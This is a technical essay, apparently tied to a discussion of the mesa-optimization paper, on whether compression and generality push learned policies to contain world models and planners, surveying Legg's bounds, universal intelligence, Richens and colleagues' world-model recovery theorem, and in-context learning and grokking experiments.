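*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* is an online version of part of a 2019 paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. One of its readers proposed a game in which heuristics seem useless. In the one-player version, the player starts with a random string and makes ten moves. On each move, the player adds an A or a B to the end of the string, and the game replaces the result with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled string of 256 bits. The player wins if the first bit of the final string is 1.

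Nobody knows a shortcut for predicting the hash, so a player who doesn't calculate it should win about half the time. A planner that can calculate it finds a winning sequence of moves after about two tries on average, because roughly half of all sequences win. If the game always started from the same string, though, the policy could store ten winning moves in ten bits, far fewer than the program for the hash takes. The planner and the model of the game save space only because the starting string varies.

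### Unrelated tasks

Unrelated tasks can each have their own structure, as different video games do. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes a single learned world model with a built-in planner that plays many distinct games. In the model's internal representations, states from the same game cluster together, clearly separated from those of other games. Training on many games can make performance collapse, which the researchers attribute to a bottleneck in the world model's architecture.

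This fits the idea that models of unrelated environments have little in common, though shared weights can still produce separate clusters. The designers supplied the planner, so the experiment does not show that a network would have learned one from the games.

### When search repays its training cost

In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, training supplies P bits of optimization, and each of N instances receives

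(P − f(x))/N + x bits,

where x is the optimization done at run time and f(x) is the cost of learning to do it. P measures training effort, not storage. One reader suggested calculating it from the share of parameter settings that achieve an equally low error, so that a result that one setting in 2^2,000 achieves would count as 2,000 bits.

With P = 10,000 and f(x) = 100x, as before, search helps only when there are more than 100 instances. For any given N, the total is a straight line in x, so above 100 instances the best choice jumps from x = 0 to x = 100, which uses up the whole training budget. With 101 instances, each receives 99 bits without search and 100 with it, so a completely different design performs only slightly better.

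The jump comes from assuming that each bit of search adds the same amount to f(x). If f(x) = x² instead, each bit adds more than the last, and the best x is N/2 until the budget runs out at N = 200. The policy then does five bits of search with ten instances and 50 bits with 100, so it combines search with heuristics over a wide range of N.

The model also assumes that every instance needs a completely different policy. A reader objected that the language model GPT-2 did well on many tasks with the same policy of predicting text. Even a little overlap can change the result. If 2% of the tuning helps in every instance, a policy without search receives at least 200 bits per instance, however many instances there are. Using the whole budget for search provides 100. With these numbers, search can do better only if less than 1% of the tuning carries over to every instance.

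The number of instances, N, is hard to define for the same reason. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that we can divide an environment into instances at several levels, and suggest varying the diversity at one level while holding the others fixed. A thousand loop-free mazes count as a thousand instances for a policy that lists the moves for each maze, but as one instance for a policy that follows the left-hand rule. N therefore depends partly on which shortcuts exist.

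Finally, the model assumes that f doesn't depend on N, because a general search method looks much the same everywhere. One reader called this "blatantly false", since practical search needs knowledge of its domain. For example, satisfying a list of logical clauses is hard in general but easy if each clause has only two terms. One of the paper's co-authors agreed that the difficulty of search varies, but suspected that environments differ mainly in how much optimization they need.

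If every bit of search also requires half a bit of stored knowledge for each instance, then f(x) = (100 + N/2)x, and search saves bits only above 200 instances. If it requires a whole bit per instance, search never saves bits. The original assumption is therefore most plausible when the instances share a model or the input describes them. Another reader made the related point that search carries over to new situations only if the system can work out its options, their consequences and their value.

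### Variety and novelty

Hubinger and colleagues expected search to be most useful when nearly every instance is new. Thane Ruthenis makes a similar argument about world models. He considers a system that stores a limited number of situations, each with an action that works well in it. In any other situation, the system combines the actions stored for the most similar situations. He assumes that the more similar two situations are, the more likely it is that the same action works well in both.

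A system that relies on stored cases does well as long as one of them is close enough to the situation it faces. If its memory is too small to hold enough cases, it has to work out the environment's state and find an action suited to that state. Ruthenis concludes that these conditions create pressure for an accurate world model.

Suppose 20 yes-or-no features describe each situation, and a good action still works if up to two of them change. Each stored case then covers 211 of about a million situations, so a modest memory of about 5,000 well-spaced cases could cover most of them. Few situations would then be truly new, even though the environment is varied. With 30 features, each case covers 466 of about a billion situations, and even 10,000 cases cover less than half a per cent of them.

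What counts as similar depends on which actions work. In one of Ruthenis's examples, shuffling all the distant galaxies would change the universe enormously but hardly affect the best plan for an AI on Earth. He doesn't know of a measure of distance that captures this, so nobody can yet calculate his condition for a real environment.

Ruthenis thinks his assumptions strongly imply the need for a world model, but he hesitates to say the same about search, because the system might compute its action more as a calculator does. His argument for world models also has a gap: a system can't handle new situations by remembering particular cases, but it could still use general heuristics, such as the left-hand rule for mazes, which needs no map.

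### The price of complete generality

A policy could prepare for new environments by having the ability to learn any environment up to some level of complexity. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves that this ability requires a longer program. Legg considers programs that read a sequence of bits and predict each next bit. Such a program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however long that takes.

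For any predictor, we can build a sequence that it never learns by making each bit the opposite of what it predicts from the bits before. A program for this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to flip its predictions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity above n, so the predictor's complexity must be at least n minus a constant.

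The bound is nearly exact, because Legg describes a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits, plus a constant, that learns all these sequences. It runs every program of up to n bits and predicts with one whose output matches the data so far. Some of these programs stop producing output, so the predictor includes a count of those that never stop, which takes up nearly all of its length. The predictor reuses one search through possible models for every sequence, but Legg doesn't show that all predictors of this length must work that way.

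A short predictor can be extremely general if it has almost unlimited time and we leave out sequences that are extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence for which some program produces the first n bits in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large enough n. This includes practically any sequence a real computer could generate. But after 100 bits, the predictor would run every program of up to 100 bits for as many as 2^101 steps each.

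Legg's bound also holds for measures of complexity that include running time, because computing the opposite of a prediction takes hardly any more work than computing the prediction. The bound therefore still applies to a policy with limited time, even if its environments are quick to compute. Legg extends the result to systems that act for rewards, since they have to predict which actions will be rewarded. Some environments reward simple actions that need no prediction, but a policy that succeeds in every environment up to a given complexity must also succeed in those that reward correct predictions.

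### Weighting environments by simplicity

A less demanding standard is to require good average performance, with more weight on simpler environments. Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of this kind in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). A policy's score is

the sum over all computable environments of 2^(−K(environment)) × expected total reward,

where the total reward in each environment is at most 1. The weights are those of Solomonoff's universal distribution.

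Under this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in only one fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learner that is more general but has no planner. The learner keeps a table of observations and actions, and usually repeats whatever has earned the most reward.

Looking ahead can raise the score further. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Climbing and sliding earns about five times as much as resting twice. A policy that always climbs would earn just as much without planning, so lookahead helps only because the agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in.

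The weighting both supports and weakens the compression argument. It favours an environment that draws a new maze at random over any typical fixed maze, because describing the fixed maze takes hundreds of extra bits. A planner that reads the map from its input is useful in the random environment. But *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score. If the maze generator takes 500 bits, success in its mazes adds practically nothing to the score.

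Planning may be necessary in a simple environment and unnecessary in a complex one. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the highest possible reward whatever the agent does. They deliberately weight each environment by its own complexity, not by the complexity of a good policy for it.

Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal is doubtful because a preference among explanations does not establish how often a system will meet each kind of task. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a broader class of measures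 that allows any non-negative weights and includes Legg and Hutter's measure.

### Changing the reference computer

The weights also depend on the reference computer, which is the language used to measure K. This matters relatively little for prediction, because changing the computer adds at most a fixed number of errors on any computable sequence. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such guarantee holds for choosing actions.

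AIXI is the uncomputable policy that gets the highest possible score under a given weighting of environments. Suppose AIXI's first move under one weighting is left. We can construct an environment where moving left first gives a reward of 0 forever and any other first move gives 1 forever. A different weighting can put 99.9% of the weight on this environment and still give some weight to every other. Under that weighting, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, although a score of at least 0.999 is possible.

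The weighting can also make an agent keep following an arbitrary policy. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives no reward after the first deviation. With enough weight on this environment, the agent does best to keep following the policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above some small threshold. The agent never discovers that it isn't in this environment, because it would have to deviate and risk losing all future reward.

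For a threshold of 0.001, programs for the ordinary computer need at most ten extra bits to run on the altered one. Translating in the other direction takes more bits, because the translator has to include the chosen policy.

Leike and Hutter can bring any computable policy arbitrarily close to the highest score by choosing the reference computer in this way. This includes a policy that does nothing, which has no planner or world model. A theorem that infers a planner and world model from a high score therefore has to restrict the reference computer or specify the environments in some other way.

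Leike and Hutter consider their altered computers unnatural, so these examples don't show that reasonable choices of computer would give such different results. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural computer. Requiring short translations to and from a standard computer doesn't solve the problem, because the standard must still be chosen.

Even with a fixed computer, a lookup table can get a high score. If each step's reward counts for 5% less than the one before, everything after the first 135 steps makes up less than 0.1% of the total. A table of AIXI's actions for those 135 steps would therefore score within 0.001 of AIXI's score. With two possible observations per step, the table would need more than 10^40 rows, so a realistic limit on size would rule it out.

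## What a general policy must encode about its environment

A high average score over many environments guarantees very little about a policy's structure, as Leike and Hutter's altered computers show. Doing well at enough goals within one environment guarantees more, because we can then work out the environment's rules from the policy's choices, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models*. Their result counts against Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

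### Goals and the regret condition

The theorem concerns a controlled Markov process with finitely many states and at least two actions. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed transition probability. The policy always sees the current state. The environment must also be communicating, meaning that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The 20-by-20 maze is a simple case in which every transition probability is 0 or 1.

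A basic goal specifies a set of acceptable states and actions, and whether one of them must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal is a list of basic goals to achieve in order, and its depth is the length of the list. A goal can also consist of several such lists, in which case completing any one of them is enough. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to carry out a repair step by step or to find an engineer and report the fault.

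The policy must meet a regret condition, which requires its chance of success on every goal up to some depth n to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for that goal. If the best policy would reach a goal half the time and δ is 0.2, this policy must reach it at least 40% of the time. The theorem applies to any policy that meets this condition, regardless of how it works or was trained.

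### Recovering one probability

Suppose a walker's environment contains a door that sticks. A push gets the walker through with probability p, and the walker can always come back to try again. To find p, we give the policy a goal with two alternatives:

- Step north first, then push the door 20 times in all and get through at most k times.
- Step south first, then push the door 20 times in all and get through more than k times.

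The first step doesn't affect the door, but it shows which alternative the policy is pursuing. We repeat the question for different values of k. If p is 0.35, the chances around the middle are as follows.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.5% | 75.5% | South |
| 6 | 41.7% | 58.3% | South |
| 7 | 60.1% | 39.9% | North |
| 8 | 76.2% | 23.8% | North |

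The best policy switches from south to north at k = 7, the median number of successes. Richens and colleagues subtract 0.5 from this switching point and divide by the 20 attempts, which gives an estimate of 0.325.

A policy with δ = 0.2 has to switch at the same point. At both k = 6 and k = 7, the worse alternative is less than 80% as likely to succeed as the better one, so the policy can't choose it. With δ = 0.5, the policy could switch at k = 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate would lie between 0.275 and 0.375.

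Each attempt adds two items to the list of basic goals, and the first step adds one, so 20 attempts make a goal of depth 41. For goals up to depth n, the theorem guarantees an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For this door and δ = 0.2, that is about 0.12 at depth 41 and 0.012 at depth 4,001. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes goals about 100 times as deep, although the error shrinks faster when δ is close to zero. Even a policy with only a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals p to within 0.034 at depth 4,001.

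The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover from a policy. With 20 attempts, the best policy makes the same choices for every success probability p below about 3.4%, because zero successes is then more likely than not. It can therefore treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible.

At the other extreme, the bound is zero when p is 0 or 1. In the 20-by-20 maze, one question is enough for each of the 760 places where a wall might stand. The policy can either step north first and later get through at that place, or step south first and later fail to get through there. Only one of these is possible, so any policy with δ below 1 must choose it, and its 760 answers together give the whole map.

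### Looking only one step ahead

The theorem needs goals with more than one stage. Richens and colleagues also consider policies that are optimal for every goal that must be met immediately after the first action, and prove that these policies' choices don't bound any transition probability.

Suppose pushing and pulling are equally likely to open a door. A policy that always pushes is then optimal whether the goal is to have the door open or closed at the next step, whatever that probability is. Since the policy's choices are the same for every value of the probability, we can't use them to find it. In general, one-step choices show at most which action is more likely to bring about a result.

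Adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than achieving new goals in an unchanged one. Suppose a switch and a lamp are always either both on or both off. The transition probabilities show how often they will both be on, which is enough to plan for any goal in that environment. But they don't show whether the switch controls the lamp, and a policy would need that information if someone rewired the lamp. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that policies that adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned the causal relationships.

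### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. Raising the maximum depth to 600 reduced these errors only to 0.155 and 0.031.

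All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The procedure still worked because they did well on average. The average error also fell with goal depth at about the rate in the theorem, with depth measured as the deepest goals the agents could handle before their average regret passed 4%.

However, these agents had explicit world models. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and used the estimates to choose its actions. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that an agent built without a model would acquire one. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own estimates. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and a frequency based on 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03.

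### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof covers only deterministic policies that observe the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, with some tradeoffs.

A randomised policy can hedge between the two alternatives. At k = 6 in the door example, a policy with δ = 0.2 could choose the worse alternative up to 70% of the time and still meet the regret condition. For randomised policies, we look for the last k at which the policy steps south at least as often as north. That k could be 5, 6 or 7, whereas a deterministic policy with the same δ has only one possible switching point. The guaranteed error for 20 attempts rises from about 0.12 to 0.23.

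The extension also requires δ to be below one half. A policy that chooses between the alternatives by tossing a fair coin always achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices carry no information about the door.

Under partial observation, Cifuentes gives the policy only signals that may not identify the current state. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same, because the goals have no time limit. A walker who can't tell where the door is will eventually push it 20 times by moving at random. After the right first step, moving at random gives the best possible chance of success. The policy only has to encode which alternative is more likely, and it may achieve the goal without ever detecting that it has.

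Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating goals in terms of the true states. If all states look the same and goals refer only to what the policy observes, a policy can be optimal without encoding anything about the transition probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false, because wandering would no longer be optimal. The extension is therefore weak evidence about systems that must work quickly from limited observations.

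Cifuentes's third result uses simpler goals. In the original proof, each alternative covers every possible order of successes and failures, about a million sequences for 20 attempts. He needs only two sequences per goal, such as eight successes in a row or 20 failures in a row. With p = 0.35, eight successes in a row are more likely than 20 failures, but nine are less likely, so an optimal policy's choices show that p is between about 0.346 and 0.365. As the sequences get longer, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

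These goals are simple to state but very unlikely to be achieved. The policy has to prefer eight successes, which have a chance of about one in 4,400, to 20 failures, which have a chance of about one in 5,500. A system that learned by trial and error would get hardly any feedback on such a choice.

### The bits in an optimal policy

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider these goals unnatural and study an ordinary reward instead. Each state has a fixed reward, at least two states have different rewards, and the policy collects as much reward as possible over time. The policy has no memory and always takes the same action in a given state. They calculate how much we learn about the environment, on average, when we find out which policy is optimal for one such reward.

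The measure used here is Shannon's mutual information, in which each bit halves the range of possibilities. It requires a prior probability distribution over environments, unlike algorithmic mutual information, which compares two particular strings. The prior here is uniform, so every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely. For n states and m actions, the mutual information is exactly n log₂ m bits.

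With three states and two actions in each state, there are eight possible policies. If we swap the effects of the two actions in one state, the optimal policy changes only in that state, where it now chooses the other action. The swap matches each environment with an equally likely one, and ties have probability zero, so each policy is optimal in one eighth of the environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore gives three bits of information about the environment.

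A full model of this environment takes far more bits. There are six combinations of state and action, each with three possible next states. The three probabilities add up to 1, so two numbers are enough for each combination, or 12 in all. At ten bits per number, the model takes 120 bits, and exact values could take infinitely many. For an environment with 20 states and five actions, the optimal policy takes about 46 bits. A model that allows any next state has 1,900 numbers and takes 19,000 bits at the same precision.

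A policy for a single reward therefore reveals only a small part of such an environment. Policies for several rewards can reveal more, but each adds at most n log₂ m bits. Reaching 120 bits in the small environment would take at least 40 rewards, and reaching 19,000 bits in the larger one would take about 410. This helps explain why Richens and colleagues need so many goals to recover a whole model.

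The formula also applies to a policy that looks only one step ahead, as long as it could start in any state. This is consistent with the result of Richens and colleagues for one-step goals. Learning that a push is more likely than a pull to open a door gives us information about the environment, but each probability could still be almost anything.

The result alone does not support the compression argument. A table with one action per state also takes n log₂ m bits, and under the uniform prior every table is equally likely to be the optimal policy. As in the coin-flip environments, a world model and a planner would only make the policy's description longer.

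The formula holds for other priors only if they stay the same when we relabel the actions separately in each state. A prior over mazes changes under such relabeling, because "north" has the same meaning in every square. For priors without this symmetry, n log₂ m is only an upper bound. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy carries.

### A lower limit on length

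The recovery theorem has a more useful consequence for compression. In an environment where every action has a certain result, a short program can question the policy and print the exact model. If c₁ is the length of that program, then

K(model) ≤ K(policy) + c₁.

As before, the model and a planner together make up such a policy, so the shortest one exceeds K(model) by at most about the planner's length. When the model is much longer than the planner and the questioning program, the shortest general policy is therefore about as long as the model, though a policy for one goal can be much shorter. This is good evidence that most of what a policy can share between goals is information about the environment.

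The lower limit depends on a very demanding definition of generality. The theorem covers goals about every state, so a policy for the maze with a film playing on its walls would also have to encode the film. Few useful policies need to be that general. When transition probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the limit applies only to an approximate model.

### Information without a separate part

Richens and colleagues define a world model as any sufficiently accurate approximation of the environment's transition probabilities. They count a policy as containing a world model if such an approximation can be derived from the policy's choices. A policy can meet this definition without having a part that stores the model or a planner that uses it.

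The theorem uses only behaviour, so it can't distinguish between the two maze robots introduced earlier, one with a list of moves and the other with a map. Wentworth gives no credit for proofs that a system merely behaves as if it had certain parts, so by his standard the theorem doesn't establish agent structure.

Richens and colleagues write that they have proved that a world model is "encoded in the agent's policy", but not "its specific use (e.g. for planning)". Harwood and colleagues state that their result "makes no claims about the form or implementation" of an internal model. Neither group claims that compression forces a general policy to reuse an internal planner and world model.

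Richens and colleagues' results are still stronger than some older theorems about behaviour. Leonard Savage's theorem shows that we can describe a sufficiently consistent decision-maker as having beliefs and preferences, but those beliefs need not be true. Richens and colleagues point out that we might even be able to assign beliefs to a policy that acts at random. Their procedure recovers the environment's actual probabilities from the policy, so the policy must contain that information.

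Richens and colleagues also criticise the good regulator theorem of 1970, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby presented as a proof that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system. They argue that the theorem shows only that the controller's action is determined by the system's state. By that standard, a controller that always takes the same action would count as a model.

Richens and colleagues go too far, though, when they conclude that a network's activations, the numbers it computes while handling an input, must encode a world model. The procedure queries the network separately about each wall or probability, so the activations during each query need to contain only the answer to that query. The rest of the information can stay in the network's parameters, in any form that produces the right answers.

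### Why the results do not imply a planner

The recovery theorem assumes a policy that succeeds at many goals. A planner would explain that ability, but the theorem's conclusion is about the environment, not about how the policy gets from a goal to an action.

A policy can even pass every test in the proof without planning. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. A policy could store the right switching point for each as a number from 0 to 20, which takes about 10,000 bits. Given one of the test goals, it would compare k with the stored number, take the corresponding first action, and choose every later action at random. By Cifuentes's argument, no policy has a better chance of success at these goals.

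The stored numbers are a rough world model, since dividing them by 20 gives approximate transition probabilities. But the policy has no planner, because it never works out a route or compares the consequences of different plans.

This policy would fail at many other goals, such as reaching a particular state at the next step. The full regret condition covers all goals up to depth n, and Cifuentes calculates that the number of these goals grows doubly exponentially with n. No realistic table could hold an action for each, so a policy of limited size would need some general way to turn goals into actions. A world model alone doesn't provide one, as Feng and Zhong's formula game shows. This argument for a planner depends on the size limit, and it has not yet ruled out a compact set of heuristics.

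## When training gives up memorising for a shared procedure

A general procedure saves space when a policy has to handle many similar tasks, but training may not produce one. Researchers can check by training networks on different numbers of tasks and then testing them on new ones. A network that learned a shared procedure should do about as well on the new tasks as on its training tasks, while one that stored each training task separately should do badly on the new ones.

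Most of these experiments use in-context learning, in which a network works out what to do from examples in its input, without changing its parameters. The tasks are prediction problems, such as labelling images. As with the mazes drawn in the input, a network with the right procedure doesn't have to store the details of any task.

### Scrambled digits

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled every image in the same way, replacing its pixels with random mixtures of all the pixels. They also shuffled the labels, so every 3 might be labelled 7. A transformer received a series of scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next image.

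For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary classifier that saw one image at a time. It had no examples to learn from, so it could only do tasks it had stored. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size. This agrees with an earlier finding, cited by Kirsch and colleagues, that networks can store a roughly constant number of bits per parameter.

The transformer went through three phases as the number of training tasks increased. With few tasks, it labelled images from those tasks correctly from the start and gained nothing from the examples. With more tasks, it improved as it saw examples, but only on its training tasks, so it was probably using the examples to recognise the task. Large enough transformers trained on at least 8,192 tasks also improved on new ones. After 99 examples, a transformer that had trained only on digits got 74% of digits right in new tasks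 and 62% of pictures of clothing, where guessing would give 10%. A network trained by gradient descent on the same number of examples got 70% and 51%.

More tasks also made the general procedure harder to find. In one run, performance hardly changed for about 35,000 steps and then improved sharply. This plateau grew longer with more tasks, and some networks were still on it when training ended after 50,000 steps. The researchers could eliminate the plateau by using the same order of labels in part of each training batch, which gave the network something easy to memorise first. Training may therefore not find a shared procedure in the time available, even when one would be useful.

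Parameter count was also a poor predictor of which kinds of network learned well from examples. The amount of working memory available while processing the examples was a better predictor. Description length doesn't include working memory, since it measures only what a network stores permanently.

### A threshold in regression

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks for which the best possible predictions can be calculated. Each task has eight hidden weights. An input is eight random numbers, and the output is their weighted sum plus noise. The transformer receives up to 16 inputs and predicts each output from the examples before it. Training used a limited number of weight sets, but new inputs and noise each time.

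A network could make the predictions in two natural ways. It could store every set of weights from its training, check how well each fits the examples, and average them, giving more influence to those that fit well. No method does better on the training tasks. It could instead use ridge regression, which calculates the weights directly from the examples, with a slight pull towards zero. Ridge regression stores no tasks and is the best method for new ones.

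A version with one weight shows how the methods differ. Suppose the stored weights are 1 and 3, the true weight in a new task is 2.2, and the first example has input 1 and output 2.2. At the experiment's noise level, the stored list gives an estimate of 2.66 and ridge regression gives 1.76. After many examples, the list's estimate approaches 3, the closest stored weight, while the ridge regression estimate approaches 2.2.

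The main network had eight layers, each 128 units wide. With up to 64 training tasks, its predictions matched those of the stored list, and with more tasks they moved towards those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then added training data without adding tasks. With up to about 16,000 tasks, the extra data made the network behave more like the list. With about 33,000 or more, it made the network behave more like ridge regression, although the list would have given a lower training error. A smaller network, with four layers of 64 units, had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

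A lack of storage probably doesn't fully explain the switch. The full list of 32,768 tasks contains 262,144 numbers, while a standard transformer of the main network's shape has about 1.6 million parameters in its layers. To use the list, the network would have to compare the examples with every stored task in a single pass, so limited computation may also have favoured regression.

The researchers also compared the network with a blurred version of the list, in which they replaced each stored set of weights with a cloud of similar ones and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better, so it wasn't just using a blurred memory of the list.

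Other results fit the compression argument. Adding layers or width to the small network raised its threshold, as expected if a larger network can store more tasks before it switches, but widening the main network had no effect. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, lowered the threshold. The threshold also roughly doubled each time the number of weights per task doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. Storing twice as many weights takes twice the space, but the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of weights. The network therefore switched to regression long before its training tasks came close to covering the range of new ones.

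### Fit against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why training would settle on a method with a higher training error. It argues that training trades off how well a method fits the data against how complex the method is. The paper studies linear regression, a classification problem and a guessing game with urns. In the game, a network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the colour of the next one. It can identify which of its training urns the balls came from, or it can count the colours so far and apply a version of Laplace's rule of succession.

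They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the predictions of the memorising method and the general one. The weights follow from the odds in favour of memorising after N training steps:

log odds = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β).

ΔL is the amount by which memorising reduces the average error on the training data. K_mem and K_gen are the complexities of the two methods. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated both complexities by writing each method as a program, including any data it needs, and compressing it with ordinary compression software. The memorising program includes the list of tasks, so it gets longer with every task, while the general program stays the same length. The other three numbers, α, β and γ, are fitted to the network's behaviour. α describes how quickly the benefit of more training falls off, β describes how heavily the network penalises complexity,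 and γ describes the overall strength of the evidence.

For example, suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1, ΔL is 0.1 and the whole complexity term is 100. After 250,000 steps the first term is only 50, so the general method dominates. The two terms are equal after a million steps. The weight on memorising rises from 5% to 95% between about 940,000 and 1,060,000 steps, so the change is quick once it begins. If more tasks double the complexity term, the switch comes after four million steps instead of one million.

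The formula fits well. The researchers compared its predictions with those of the networks while varying network width, the number of examples and the size of the tasks. On average, it accounted for 97% of the variance in the regression outputs and agreed with 92% of the classifications. In the urn game, the rank correlation was 0.97. The formula also worked for combinations of task count and training time not used to fit it. It worked less well without the assumptions about complexity and diminishing returns.

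They also used the formula to predict that the time before a network returns to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks. This held in the urn game, although the networks trained on the most tasks took even longer than predicted.

Raventós and colleagues found that above the threshold, more training only brought the network closer to ridge regression. When they trained small networks for four times as long, the threshold stayed where it was. Wurgaft and colleagues instead report a slow drift back to memorising, even with many tasks. By their formula, the return can take arbitrarily long when the two methods make nearly the same predictions, so an experiment of limited length can't easily distinguish a permanent switch from a very slow reversal.

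Larger networks also memorised more. The fitted value of β fell exponentially as the networks got wider, so the penalty for complexity became weaker. This is a problem for applying the compression argument to very large networks, because the pressure towards short procedures may fade as the capacity to memorise answers grows.

The study is still some of the best evidence that training favours short descriptions, because the researchers estimated the lengths of the competing methods and used them to predict what networks would do. However, it compares a long list with a short program, and doesn't test the harder choice between two short programs. Wurgaft and colleagues also consider it a crucial limitation that they used a simple formula to convert program length into how complex a method is for a transformer to implement.

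### Grokking

In the regression experiments, networks could learn the general method first and return to memorising later. The opposite happens in grokking, where a network memorises its training data, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly generalises. The usual example is addition modulo 113, in which the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A table of the answers for all 12,769 pairs of numbers takes about 87,000 bits, but a program that adds the numbers and takes the remainder is far shorter.

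*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the network develops two circuits, or internal mechanisms, that each produce an answer. One has memorised the training examples and the other does the arithmetic. Once the answers are right, the network can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger parameters. Weight decay pushes parameters to be smaller, so training favours the circuit that reaches a given confidence with smaller parameters, which the paper calls the more efficient one.

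The memorising circuit becomes less efficient with every additional example, because it has to store another answer. The arithmetic circuit already gives the right answer to each new example, so its efficiency stays the same. Above some critical number of examples, the arithmetic circuit is therefore more efficient. The network memorises first because it learns the arithmetic circuit more slowly. Weight decay then gradually shifts strength from the memorising circuit to the arithmetic one.

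Varma and colleagues tested this in one-layer transformers. To isolate memorising, they trained some networks on random labels, which follow no rule. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger parameters to reach the same confidence, while networks that relied on arithmetic did not. The results varied a lot between runs, and some memorising circuits were more efficient than some arithmetic ones.

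Varma and colleagues also predicted that the switch could be reversed. They took networks that had learned to add perfectly and continued training them on a small subset of the same examples. When the subset was below the critical size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero. The networks had seen no new or conflicting examples, so the smaller number of examples alone caused the return to memorising. The final accuracy didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay, as predicted.

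Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. The researchers trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six improved late in training, but only to middling accuracy, such as 83%. This is weaker support, because the theory allowed for such mixtures but didn't require them.

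The main gap in the explanation is that grokking can also happen without weight decay, though usually more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar preference. They also measure efficiency by parameter size rather than description length, and Vendrov doubts that the two exert the same pressure. Here both favour arithmetic over a long table, so the experiments can't separate their effects.

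The trade-off between fit and complexity helps explain why memorising comes first in modular addition but later in regression. In regression, the stored list always has a lower training error, and this advantage accumulates until it outweighs the penalty for complexity. In modular addition, both circuits answer every training example correctly, so memorising has little or no advantage in fit to accumulate. It leads early only because the network learns it faster.

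### Measuring complexity during the switch

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured how far they could compress networks at each stage of training. Ordinary compression works badly because most of the information in the parameters is random noise left over from training, so they first rounded the parameters and simplified each layer as much as they could without changing the training error by more than a set amount. Compressing the result with a standard program produced files 30 to 40 times smaller than without these steps.

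They trained networks on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, using 20% or 30% of the possible pairs. The networks' compressed size rose while they memorised and fell when they generalised, as one would expect if a short procedure had replaced a long list of answers. Without a penalty on complexity, the networks generally remained large when compressed and never generalised.

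But the clearest results come from networks trained with a penalty that DeMoss and colleagues designed to make each layer simpler, so the penalty itself caused part of the fall in complexity. Networks with ordinary weight decay also generalised late, but a cruder version of the measurement missed the rise and fall in some of them. Even the smallest compressed networks were too large to give a useful mathematical guarantee of accuracy on new data, which would require a compressed size of only a few thousand bits when training on 20% of the pairs. The compressed networks may also have been much longer than the shortest program for the task.

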